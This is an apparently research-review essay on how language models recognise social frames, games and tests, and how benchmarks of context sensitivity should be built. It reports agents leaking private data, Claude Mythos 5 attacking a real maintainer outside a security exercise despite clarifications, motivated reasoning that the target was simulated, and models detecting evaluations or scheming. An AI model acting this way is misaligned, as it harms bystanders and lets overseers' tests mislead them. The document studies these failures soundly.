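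Training may instead give a model a default manner that it falls back on when doing a task. In the word-choice task, many models wrote "a" where the context called for "the", yet readily rejected the same sentence when someone else had written it. The drift of instruction-tuned models' prose towards an informational style looks like a similar default. For an agent, the default seems to be thoroughness, so an agent that has found twelve items sends all twelve. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) shows that further training on harmless material can break a model's contextual privacy, but this doesn't prove that ordinary training causes the leaks.

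An agent's surroundings can also change its default behaviour. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so, and interprets this as a change in what they treat as appropriate. People also adjust to those around them, as Goffman would expect. For example, a guest at a wake may tell a rude story after hearing others do so. But an agent with access to someone's medical letters should be less easily influenced.

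Finally, the tests may exaggerate the gap between what models recognise and what they act on. Asking only questions whose answer is "No", or telling the model which assumption is false, inflates its recognition scores. Unreadable replies and tasks chosen for their difficulty make it look worse at acting on what it recognises. These faults probably account for a good part of the reported differences.

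Models leak much less private information when they have to judge whether sharing it is appropriate before they act. *Privacy in Action* introduced a prompt that makes the agent list each flow of information, with its sender, recipient and terms, and decide whether it is appropriate before writing a message. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33.1% to 8.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%, though the messages became slightly less helpful. Writing out the decisions helped, especially for a smaller model. Qwen3-14B leaked in 15.9% of cases with that step and 30.6% without it.

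The researchers then examined the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| It wrongly judged the disclosure acceptable | 18 |
| It judged correctly and leaked anyway | 11 |
| It never listed the disclosure | 3 |
| Other causes, such as an unreliable marker | 4 |

Before the prompt, the model had leaked information in about 178 of the 493 cases. Once it had to consider each disclosure, it acted against its own correct judgement in only 11. This model, at least, rarely broke a norm after recognising that it applied. Far more often, it had not considered whether the norm applied. In the terms used for frames, that is closer to a failure of recognition than of adjustment, even though the model would have answered correctly if asked.

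Goel and Gurevych's results support the same conclusion. When three agents had to name the recipient and the norms suitable for that person before writing, the leak rate among the tasks they attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of messages containing everything they should rose from 63.2% to 86.3%, so the agents had not merely become more cautious. A separate filter that removed sensitive items from finished messages also reduced leaks, but it cut the share of complete messages to 22.5% because it had no information about what the task required.

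A prompt like this also hints to the agent that somebody cares about the recipients, and real users rarely give such hints. A chatbot could still answer the same question before every draft. For a eulogy, it would first note who will be at the service and what they would rather not hear. Whether this improves eulogies as much as office messages is untested.

### What developers ask of their models

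Developers publish documents about how their models should handle such situations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version, which described a warm, empathetic and helpful default style and how to adapt it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec and retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases that instructions don't cover. The new version describes instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The word "ordinarily" matters for the message to Nora, because the instruction clearly covered the whole list and a model would have needed judgement about Nora to shorten it.

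Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* requires Claude to weigh what it owes to Anthropic, to the operators who build products on it, and to the users of those products. Anthropic may also add guidelines on particular subjects, often to supply context that Claude lacks by default. Operators can supply context too. If a funeral director's website runs on Claude, the operator's instructions can describe the setting once, and Claude will then treat a visitor's request for "a few words about my uncle" as a request for a eulogy, not a retirement toast.

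Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how the company intends its models to behave, though it notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Actual behaviour can fall well short of such intentions. Claude Opus 5, released about six months later, leaked the least of all the agents that Guo and colleagues tested, but it still passed on protected information in nearly a third of their tasks.

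## Can a model tell a game, a story or a test from the real thing?

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 sent the user's whole to-do list to Nora, a character who wanted a status update. Nobody's privacy suffered because this was a test, but the same message might have embarrassed someone in a real office. An agent that has only the request and the list can hardly tell such a test from real work.

Keying, as when friends turn insults into a comic roast, is also common in writing. A user who has just left the hospital and writes "Tell my sister that Dad died this morning" is asking for a few careful sentences that the sister may remember for years. In a play, the same words are a line of dialogue, and the playwright may want the message that follows to be clumsy. In a language exam, they are an exercise in reported speech, and condolences would be out of place.

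People in a theatre rarely mistake the play for real events. They bought tickets, they are sitting in the dark facing a stage, and a curtain marks the beginning and end of the performance. Goffman called such markers brackets. During the performance, costumes, tone of voice and other people's laughter remind the audience that they are watching a play. Written brackets include "Act II", "let's pretend" and "Question 4 (3 marks)". A model has only the written ones, and a user can easily leave them out or fake them.

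A model can also lose track, partway through a long task, of whether something is real or part of a game or story. When the task outgrows the amount of text the model can process at once, software often replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits that the session began as a game, or describes a real person as a character, the model has to continue from that summary.

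### A robot that plays a doctor

In *Beyond pretend-reality dualism*, Höhn, Nasir and colleagues (2024) applied frame analysis to role-play with two models, Mistral Large and Vicuña-13B. Two researchers held twelve conversations with them, totalling about 630 turns. The models were instructed to play Robi, a robot from the planet Elektoria, and during the conversation Robi took on a second role, such as a doctor. Goffman called this layering of one keying on another lamination.

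Three annotators labelled every turn for both the inner and the outer game, using a scheme from a 1993 study of children's pretend play. A turn could act out the game, set it up, argue about its arrangements or have nothing to do with it. "I'll be the doctor, and you can be the patient" sets up the inner game of doctor, but it also acts out the outer game, because Robi, who says it, is a character in that game. Whenever the players dropped the inner game, they kept playing the outer one, and the models never left both to speak as AI language models.

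The models played doctors fairly well and animals poorly. Asked to play a relative, they sometimes talked about relatives instead of speaking as one. When the researchers gave the user a Brazilian background, the models brought up carnivals and rainforests, which have little to do with visiting a doctor.

The annotators often disagreed about the inner game. Their agreement was 60.4% on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. In a published extract, the agent's question "What's wrong?" is labelled as an argument about the game's arrangements, but it could equally be the doctor's first question to the patient. If trained annotators can't tell which is meant from a transcript, a model will sometimes get it wrong too.

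The extract also begins with the agent announcing the game. The study therefore shows that models could keep two frames apart when both were stated, but it gives little evidence that they would notice a game nobody had announced.

### Told that someone is watching

People often behave differently when they know someone is observing them. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tested whether a model's language changes too. In each of 100 debates, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence is conscious. The researchers used five different notices about who was observing, each in 20 debates.

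The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "He was late for the bus and late for the wedding" has 8 different words out of 11, a ratio of 0.73. The table shows how much the ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

| What the notice told the agents | Rise in ratio | Average message, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
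| You are under observation and evaluation (no university named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is observing you, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

In the most important comparison, agents observed by researchers and agents told that nobody was observing differed by 4.3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only the first and last rows differ significantly on this measure. The agents with an audience also wrote longer messages than all the others. The statistical evidence for this is much stronger, but the difference is only 31 to 41 characters, or about half a dozen words.

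Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that the agents responded to the meaning of the notice and not just to its vocabulary. The notice that denied any observation contained the same words, such as "monitored" and "evaluated", with "NOT" in front of them, and the ratio rose less. This argument depends on a difference that is not secure, because each condition had only one wording and a quirk of that wording could explain the result. The study also had no condition without a notice, and a notice denying observation may itself have an effect.

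The results also call for caution because the paper describes the AI-auditor condition in one place as observation by a machine and in another as a reworded version of the private setting. When four conditions were repeated, three gave the same averages to a tenth of a point, although independent sets of 20 debates with this much variation would typically differ by about two points. The repeat therefore adds less confidence than the close match suggests.

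Even if the effect were well established, it would be evidence only that a model adjusts to a situation it has been told about, not that it can recognise a test nobody has announced. A model told that researchers will evaluate its answers may write more formally for the same reason that it writes differently for a newspaper.

### Recognising a test

A disguised test is a fabrication from the model's side, because the researchers know it is a test and the model has to work that out.

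In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and scored the transcript by the share of answers in which the model called it a test. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

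The models scored from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. On a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues built on, models had scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

The questions also serve as a list of cues, including whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone, whether the requester already seems to know what a good answer looks like, and whether the exchange has informal phrasing and follow-ups that react to what came before. For example, a requester who claims to be a niece and replies to a draft with "shorter, and he hated that photo" is probably real.

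A conversation can also be both a real task and a test. On two benchmarks made from realistic work, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered "test" when asked about the transcript's origin, but almost never when asked about the motive behind it. These answers are compatible because a real piece of work reused as an exam item, which is a keying, still looks like work.

The AUROC measures how well a model ranks transcripts, but not how often it mistakes real use for a test. In a further experiment with real coding sessions, about half of the models' answers classified the sessions as tests. Every model also rated sessions as more realistic when Claude Opus 4.5 had been the assistant, which has nothing to do with why the user was there. The question also raises the possibility of a test, which a model in actual use would have to consider unprompted.

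Models say they might be in a test much less often when nobody asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models wrote with what a linear probe could detect in their hidden states. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test. The two measures were also only weakly correlated across individual prompts, with correlations below 0.19.

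The probe is weak evidence that the models recognise tests without mentioning it in their output. The real prompts came from everyday chats and the test prompts from a benchmark on honesty, so they also differ in subject and style. The researchers showed that a random direction in the hidden state did not separate the prompts as well. This rules out a trivial explanation, but the probe may still have picked up a difference in topic.

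Some models mention tests far more often than these six. Li and colleagues recount that in 2025 Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

How often models suspect a test also depends on the setting. *SayDo* (2026) put models in control of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. In episodes with readable reasoning, the models suspected a test 19% of the time when they gave a single reply and 6% of the time when they controlled the robot step by step. Most of the suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

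This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, because a blatant hazard may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. Other evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

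A model can also recognise a test but misjudge which norm the researchers are testing. In one *SayDo* episode, a model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the pour.

### A contest with a bystander

A capture-the-flag exercise is a staged break-in. Contestants break into computers set up for the purpose and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses such exercises to measure what models can do. During one of them in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world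 harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

During the task, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the organisers had invented them. This suggests that it mistook a bystander for part of the game, which would be a fairly innocent explanation. If so, it should have stopped once it learned that the person was real.

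Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of the model's work from shortly before the most serious step, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the actions would affect real people. They tried nine different numbers of clarifications. For each, the model continued from the edited summary 25 times in a simulation with no internet access. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

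With about four clarifications, the model's answers became mostly correct, describing the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and it still continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

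Misframing alone therefore can't explain the model's behaviour. When asked, the model drew the right conclusion from the information it had, but it went on as before. The prohibition worked much better than telling the model the facts that made it necessary. A person who learned that the target was a stranger would hardly need the prohibition.

Three features of the experiment weaken this conclusion slightly. The summary still listed further steps of the attack, so the model's own plan conflicted with the new facts. The "continued" category also includes runs in which the model prepared an attack without carrying it out. And asking the model about harm gives it a hint, as it did in the privacy tests. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued contained any explicit reasoning about real harm, so in many runs the model may never have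 reasoned about it at all.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear for just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

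### Cues read in one direction

When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, it often relied on cues that could also fit a real person. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Many human programmers keep such a file, so it is weak evidence either way. In 12% of answers the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was made up. In some answers it reasoned circularly that a responsible exercise would never involve a real stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one.

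Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the task continue. The pattern is partly to be expected, because the maintainer was real and so most arguments to the contrary would be bad.

In a more convincing experiment, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of its attack, with all 16 clarifications in place. As the attack went on, the model more often said that the maintainer was simulated. But another model judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in only one. Mythos 5's mistaken view seems to have been partly a result of the attack as well as a cause of it. Anthropic found a similar bias in its earlier incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real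 internet.

Even if the model honestly believed that the target was fictional, it would have needed to be very sure to justify the risk. Suppose that winning the game gains *R* points and harming a real person loses *L* points. If *p* is the probability that the person is fictional, attacking is worthwhile on average only if *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* must exceed *L*/(*R* + *L*). With invented values of 10 for *R* and 1,000 for *L*, the model would have to be 99% sure. In one run, the model described the set-up in its reasoning as "presumably staged", while noting that another user involved was real. The calculation also understates the case against attacking, because the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise whether real or fictional.

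### Two kinds of suspicion

The researchers then gave eight models 100 invented security exercises to see how widespread the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
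| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra was right that these exercises were simulated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. A model's claim that it is in a simulation isn't reliable in general, though. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

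A model that suspects it is in a simulation will probably react in the opposite way to one that suspects its conduct is being tested. The first may conclude that nobody can get hurt, while the second has a reason to respect limits because it thinks researchers are checking whether it does. Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be being tested in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models considered this possibility much more often and attacked far less. They may have become more careful about strangers, or better at noticing when the stranger is part of a test.

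## What should a test of context sensitivity measure?

A low score on most of the tests described so far could mean that a model missed the situation, didn't know its norms, or knew them and wrote something unsuitable anyway. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself.

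Most of the abilities in the review have several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately. For context sensitivity, the parts are recognising the situation, knowing its norms and adjusting the response. A researcher can separate them by giving the model four versions of the same request.

### Four versions of one request

The request can state the social situation or only imply it, and the model can judge a finished text or produce one. Combining these choices gives four kinds of test, each of which requires different abilities.

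| | Judging a finished text | Producing a text |
|---|---|---|
| Frame stated | Norm knowledge | Norm knowledge and adjustment |
| Frame implied | Recognition and norm knowledge | Recognition, norm knowledge and adjustment |

Suppose a user uploads a picture of a boy in a school jumper and writes, "Can you write a line to go under this picture of Daniel?" The picture could be for a family album, for the order of service at his funeral, or for the school's page of portraits. To state the frame, the researcher adds a sentence such as "It's for his funeral." To imply it, they add one of these instead:

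- "It's going in next to the beach ones." (family album)
- "The printer needs it before the service on Friday." (funeral)
- "The office wants it to match the rest of 4B." (school portrait)

The model chooses among three finished captions, one suited to each frame, in the judging cells and writes its own caption in the producing cells. For an image editor, prints would replace captions. The scores below are invented and assume 100 requests of this kind for each frame in each cell.

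| Invented scores | Stated, judging | Implied, judging | Stated, producing | Implied, producing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family album | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Funeral | 96% | 88% | 84% | 40% |
| School portrait | 92% | 88% | 52% | 50% |

The last column is closest to ordinary use, and its average is 60%. That average doesn't separate two unrelated faults. In the funeral case, the model usually picks the right caption from the cue alone, but when it writes its own, stating the frame raises its score by 44 points. It can recognise the funeral when a question directs it to the occasion, but mostly doesn't when it is writing a caption. The agents that leaked private information in office tasks behaved in much the same way.

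Stating the frame barely helps with the school portrait. The model can identify the right caption, but writes an unsuitable one about half the time. It might, for example, mention Daniel's lovely smile when the school wants only a name and a class. The model is failing to adjust what it writes, and better cues wouldn't fix that. The high scores for the family album may mean very little, because a model that writes a warm caption for every picture of a child would also get them.

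For a fair comparison, judging scores have to be corrected for guessing, since a model that understood nothing would still choose the right caption a third of the time. If the model knows the answer in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. The funeral scores of 96% and 88% then correspond to *k* values of 94% and 82%, so implying the frame lowers the corrected judging score by 12 points, still far less than 44.

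The judging and producing versions must also give the model the same information. In their questions with false assumptions, Sieker and Zarrieß told the model the assumption only when it judged. The three captions in the example have a milder form of this problem, because they reveal that the occasion matters. Showing one caption at a time and asking whether it is suitable reveals less.

Finally, the test needs enough items. With 100 requests in a cell, chance alone often produces differences of several points, so the gaps of 2 and 4 points in the table are too small to show a real difference.

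### The arithmetic of contrast pairs

Scoring requests in pairs within each cell shows whether the model responds to the cue at all. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed taking items from an existing test and changing each one slightly so that the right answer changes. A model gets credit only if it answers the original and every changed version correctly.

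Requiring both answers in a pair to be right lowers scores considerably. A model that gets 60% of single items right will get 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs right if its errors are independent. Random guessing among three labels gets 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, of pairs right. A score of 36% on pairs is therefore not necessarily worse than 60% on single items, and comparing the two directly makes a model look worse than it is.

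A model's errors on the two items of a pair may not be independent. A model that gets 60% of single items right can score anywhere from 20% on pairs, if it never fails both items, to 60%, if it always gets both right or both wrong. A score well below 36%, the result expected if errors are independent, suggests that the model often gives both items the same answer. Three of Gardner and colleagues' ten tests show the difference. Multiplying the first two scores in each row gives the score expected for that test if errors are independent.

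| Test | Original items | Changed items | Both right, if independent | Both right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 79.0% | 77.8% |
| Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 29.8% | 17.3% |

The last test uses sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". If the ending is changed to "with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The model tended to choose the same word whatever the ending was. Testing each sentence on its own would hardly have revealed this. A chatbot that writes the same warm caption for the album and the funeral would show the same pattern.

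These models are old, but the method doesn't depend on them. The researchers tested one another and did almost as well on the changed items as on the originals, so the changed items were not simply harder. On film reviews they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the changed versions, and their largest drop on any of the four tests they tried was 6.8 points.

Writing the pairs takes one to three minutes per item for most of the tests. Gardner and colleagues advise experts to write them without checking which items a particular model fails, because otherwise the test measures that model's quirks. Several tests in earlier sections used items that a particular model had already failed, including the office tasks, on which another agent had leaked information.

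Contrast pairs can show that a model lacks an ability but can't prove that it has one, because nobody can write every variation of a request. A model that distinguishes "the service on Friday" from "the beach ones" may still miss the cue in "he would have hated the fuss".

### Changes that should make no difference

A model could pass many contrast pairs by treating every detail as a cue, so the test also needs invariance checks, which are pairs where an irrelevant detail changes and the right answer stays the same. If the printer needs the caption by Thursday instead of Friday, or Daniel's jumper is green instead of blue, the caption should be just as suitable for a funeral.

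Contrast pairs detect under-adjustment, and invariance pairs detect over-adjustment. A model that always writes a funeral caption fails every contrast pair and passes every invariance pair. A model that switches to the right frame whenever the cue requires it, but also switches frames whenever anything else changes, passes every contrast pair and fails every invariance pair. Averaging the two scores would give both models 50%, so researchers should report each score separately.

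A chatbot rarely writes the same caption twice, even for an identical request, so "the same answer" can't mean the same words. A researcher could collect ten captions for each version of the request and compare how many in each set suit a funeral. Nieth and colleagues compared human samples with one another, which served the same purpose.

Some tests of personalised assistants, which remember details about their users, already check for over-adjustment. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions on subjects unrelated to anything the user has said they like, so any personal reference in the answer is out of place. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) covers details that are sensitive, out of date or repeated too often. In its examples, an assistant recommending a hotel shouldn't mention the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery, and one answering a question about buying a car shouldn't lecture the user about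 an upcoming presentation. A chatbot that mentions last month's funeral in every later answer would fail in the same way.

### When people disagree

Each request discussed so far has had one suitable answer, but people often disagree about what is appropriate. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. According to *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity rather than mistakes. The paper is about training models, but the same reasoning applies to testing them.

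It helps to ask people both what the occasion is and what would suit it. If they disagree about the occasion, the cue is ambiguous and the item is a poor test of recognition. If they agree that it is a funeral but disagree about whether a joke is acceptable, the norm is unsettled, and a majority vote would throw away useful information.

A fairer score compares the model's estimate with the whole spread of opinion. Suppose 50% of a panel think a joke suits a eulogy, 30% find it borderline and 20% find it out of place. Model A predicts that everyone will like it. Model B predicts 40%, 40% and 20%. One simple measure of error adds up the differences between prediction and panel and halves the total:

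- Model A: (50 + 30 + 20)/2 = 50 points
- Model B: (10 + 10 + 0)/2 = 10 points

A majority vote would give Model A full marks and Model B at best a tie, although only Model B's answers reflect the one mourner in five who will mind. Strimling and colleagues had about 40 ratings for each combination of behaviour and situation, enough for a rough comparison of this kind, but they scored the models only against the average.

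When the model writes the text, a panel can rate its drafts alongside drafts by people. The share of raters who find a draft seriously wrong is worth reporting separately, because the average rating can hide it.

### Credit for a good question

If a request contains no cue, asking what the picture is for is probably the best reply, but a test that accepts only finished captions would mark it wrong. A test can avoid this by including a version without a cue in each set and accepting a question as a correct reply to it. In a set with two clear versions and one ambiguous one, a model that always asks gets one out of three right, and a model that never asks gets at most two.

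A model should get credit for asking a question only if the answer would change the caption. It should get credit for "What is the picture for?" but usually not for "How old is Daniel?" The researcher can then answer the question and score the resulting caption, since some models may ask and then write what they would have written anyway. A model should also get some credit for stating an assumption at the top of a draft.

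### Frames that change, and tests that look like tests

The social situation can change during a conversation. Suppose a user has spent several messages planning a speech for their uncle's retirement, then writes, "He died on Sunday. Can you still do something short with what you have?" A good answer keeps the details about buses and pigeons but drops the toast and the jokes about finally having time to sleep in. The test should count any material the model wrongly keeps or drops.

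*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 conversations in which earlier information either still applies, carries over to a related task or no longer applies. For example, a user who wanted something entirely online later decides that a mix of online and in-person is better, so a reply that follows the old requirement is wrong. The researchers also varied how many turns separate the evidence from the final request, and whether the user states a preference, reveals it by a choice or lets it emerge over several turns. Researchers could vary the cues to a social frame in the same ways.

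Tests with a simulated user can miss such changes if the user's personality is fixed. In *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 tended to introduce jokes as a conversation went on, and lost points with simulated users whose profiles included a dislike of humour. A real user might have warmed to the jokes or become more irritated, but the simulated user could not change.

Models can also often tell that they are being tested. Contrast pairs give some protection because both requests look equally artificial. If suspicion only makes a model more careful, it should do so for both requests, and a model that ignores the cue will still fail one of them. This protection is incomplete because a suspicious model may also search harder for the detail that matters. Researchers should at least put the two requests in separate conversations.

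Evaluators can also ask the model in a separate run whether each request looks like a test, then check whether it scores better on the ones it says do. Li and colleagues found that the best questions to ask differ between model families, and that using one fixed set can understate a model's ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 on their scale from 0.5 to 1. Waiting for models to mention a test unprompted would miss much more of this ability, since many rarely do.

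### Can a language model mark the answers?

Marking thousands of captions by hand is slow, so researchers often have another language model do it. That judge performs the task in the "stated, judging" cell, and can make the same mistakes as the model it marks.

Liu and colleagues gave automatic judges one reply at a time, along with the conversation, and asked whether it used the user's information correctly, too little or too much. In a sample of 100 conversations that people also judged, people recognised 94.4% of the replies that used too little of the user's information, and the best reported automatic judge recognised 63.9%. Only about a third of the 100 conversations have this fault, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

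The judges often detected an error but got its direction backwards, marking 26.6% of the replies that ignored relevant information as having used information that didn't apply. A researcher relying on them would conclude that a model over-adjusts to context and then train it to pay even less attention to it. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so the judges' main difficulty was deciding how much the information should matter, rather than finding it.

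A test should also count how often a model objects to correct replies. Kimi K2.5 recognised 66.5% of the errors but also objected to 24.6% of the correct replies. A judge that always answered "too much" would have recognised 67.7% of the errors, because some errors count as recognised in either direction, but it would also have rejected every correct reply.

The "right" answers in this test are also debatable. Two people independently judged how much each piece of information should matter, then settled their differences. Their final judgments matched the benchmark's 86.3% of the time.

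An audit from June 2026 shows that an automatic judge can label one feature of an answer well and another poorly. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used Llama models to label how three open models, either identical to the judges or different in size, answered questions from Reddit. Two people each checked 150 labels for every feature. They agreed with the judge 99% and 96% of the time on whether an answer took an outsider's view of a culture, but only 51% and 73% of the time on whether it stayed on the subject, which is one of Grice's conversational maxims.

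That second figure is poor even though the check was lenient. The two people saw the judge's label and only had to say whether it was correct.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, produced most of these labels and was also one of the three models under test. When Pawar and colleagues tried a judge from another model family, its agreement with the original was 0.73. They also warn that one phrase can affect two supposedly separate scores. "I understand how frustrating that is" counts as empathy, and its "I" also makes the speaker sound like an insider. Similarly, a judge might rate a condolence note as suitable for a funeral just because it sounds warm.

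Rahman and colleagues' test depends even more on a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the 50 user profiles, played the users and scored every reply on seven qualities, including how well its formality and humour suited the user. GPT-5 came first with an average of 3.94 out of 5. The human check covered five profiles, and the paper reports "strong alignment" without a figure. Claude ranked fourth of five, so the researchers saw no sign that it favoured itself, but it could still have scored its own replies too generously.

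Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five models and three people scored the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation in scores between two people, between two models, and between a model and a person.

| What they scored | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
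|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer makes things up | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether it meets checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but the models agreed much less with people. The models seem to share a standard that people don't, and averaging more of them only measures that standard more precisely. Most of the gap disappears on checkable requirements. Comparing each model with the average of all three people would have hidden part of the problem, because it is easier to agree with an average than with one person's scores. On checkable requirements, that comparison would have made the models look better than people.

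Two other common reasons to trust a judge, consistent scores and high raw agreement, are equally weak. A judge can give the same score every time and still agree little with people, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If two judges each call captions suitable 95% of the time at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of captions.

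Automatic judges are therefore best kept to checkable questions, such as whether the caption gives Daniel's full name or contains a joke. People who know the community should decide whether the caption suits the funeral. If that is too expensive, researchers can at least test the judge with contrast pairs, giving it the same caption once for the album and once for the funeral. If both get the same mark, the frame did not affect the judge's marking.

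### What existing tests cover

Each of the four cells contains some of the tests from earlier sections, though few of these concern everyday occasions.

| | Judging | Producing |
|---|---|---|
| Frame stated | Strimling and colleagues' ratings of behaviour | Nieth and colleagues' registers; Nayak and colleagues' pictures of ceremonies |
| Frame implied | Rezaei and colleagues' videos; Li and colleagues' transcripts | Guo and colleagues' office tasks; Jacniacki and Bilski's group chats |

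Some tests don't fit a single cell. For example, Yerukola and colleagues' picture pairs state the country, but the model has to find the relevant detail itself.

The "implied, producing" cell matters most to users, but its tests mainly concern privacy and the habits of particular groups. None of the tests described so far scores what a model writes in response to an ordinary request that hints at a funeral or a school photo day. Tests of image generators have the same gap.

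Researchers have measured some of the differences between cells. Bassignana and colleagues compared what models wrote when a social class was named and when it wasn't, and Chen and colleagues had models both judge and answer requests about where a photograph was taken. But none of these studies tested the same items in all four cells, so nobody can yet say for any everyday occasion how much of a model's failure comes from not recognising the situation and how much from not adjusting to it.

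### Would natural conversations be better?

Constructed pairs look artificial, and real users rarely write two requests that differ by a single word. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks, so a test built from real conversations would fill a gap. It would also include the spelling mistakes, half-finished thoughts and local customs that researchers forget to include when they write their own examples.

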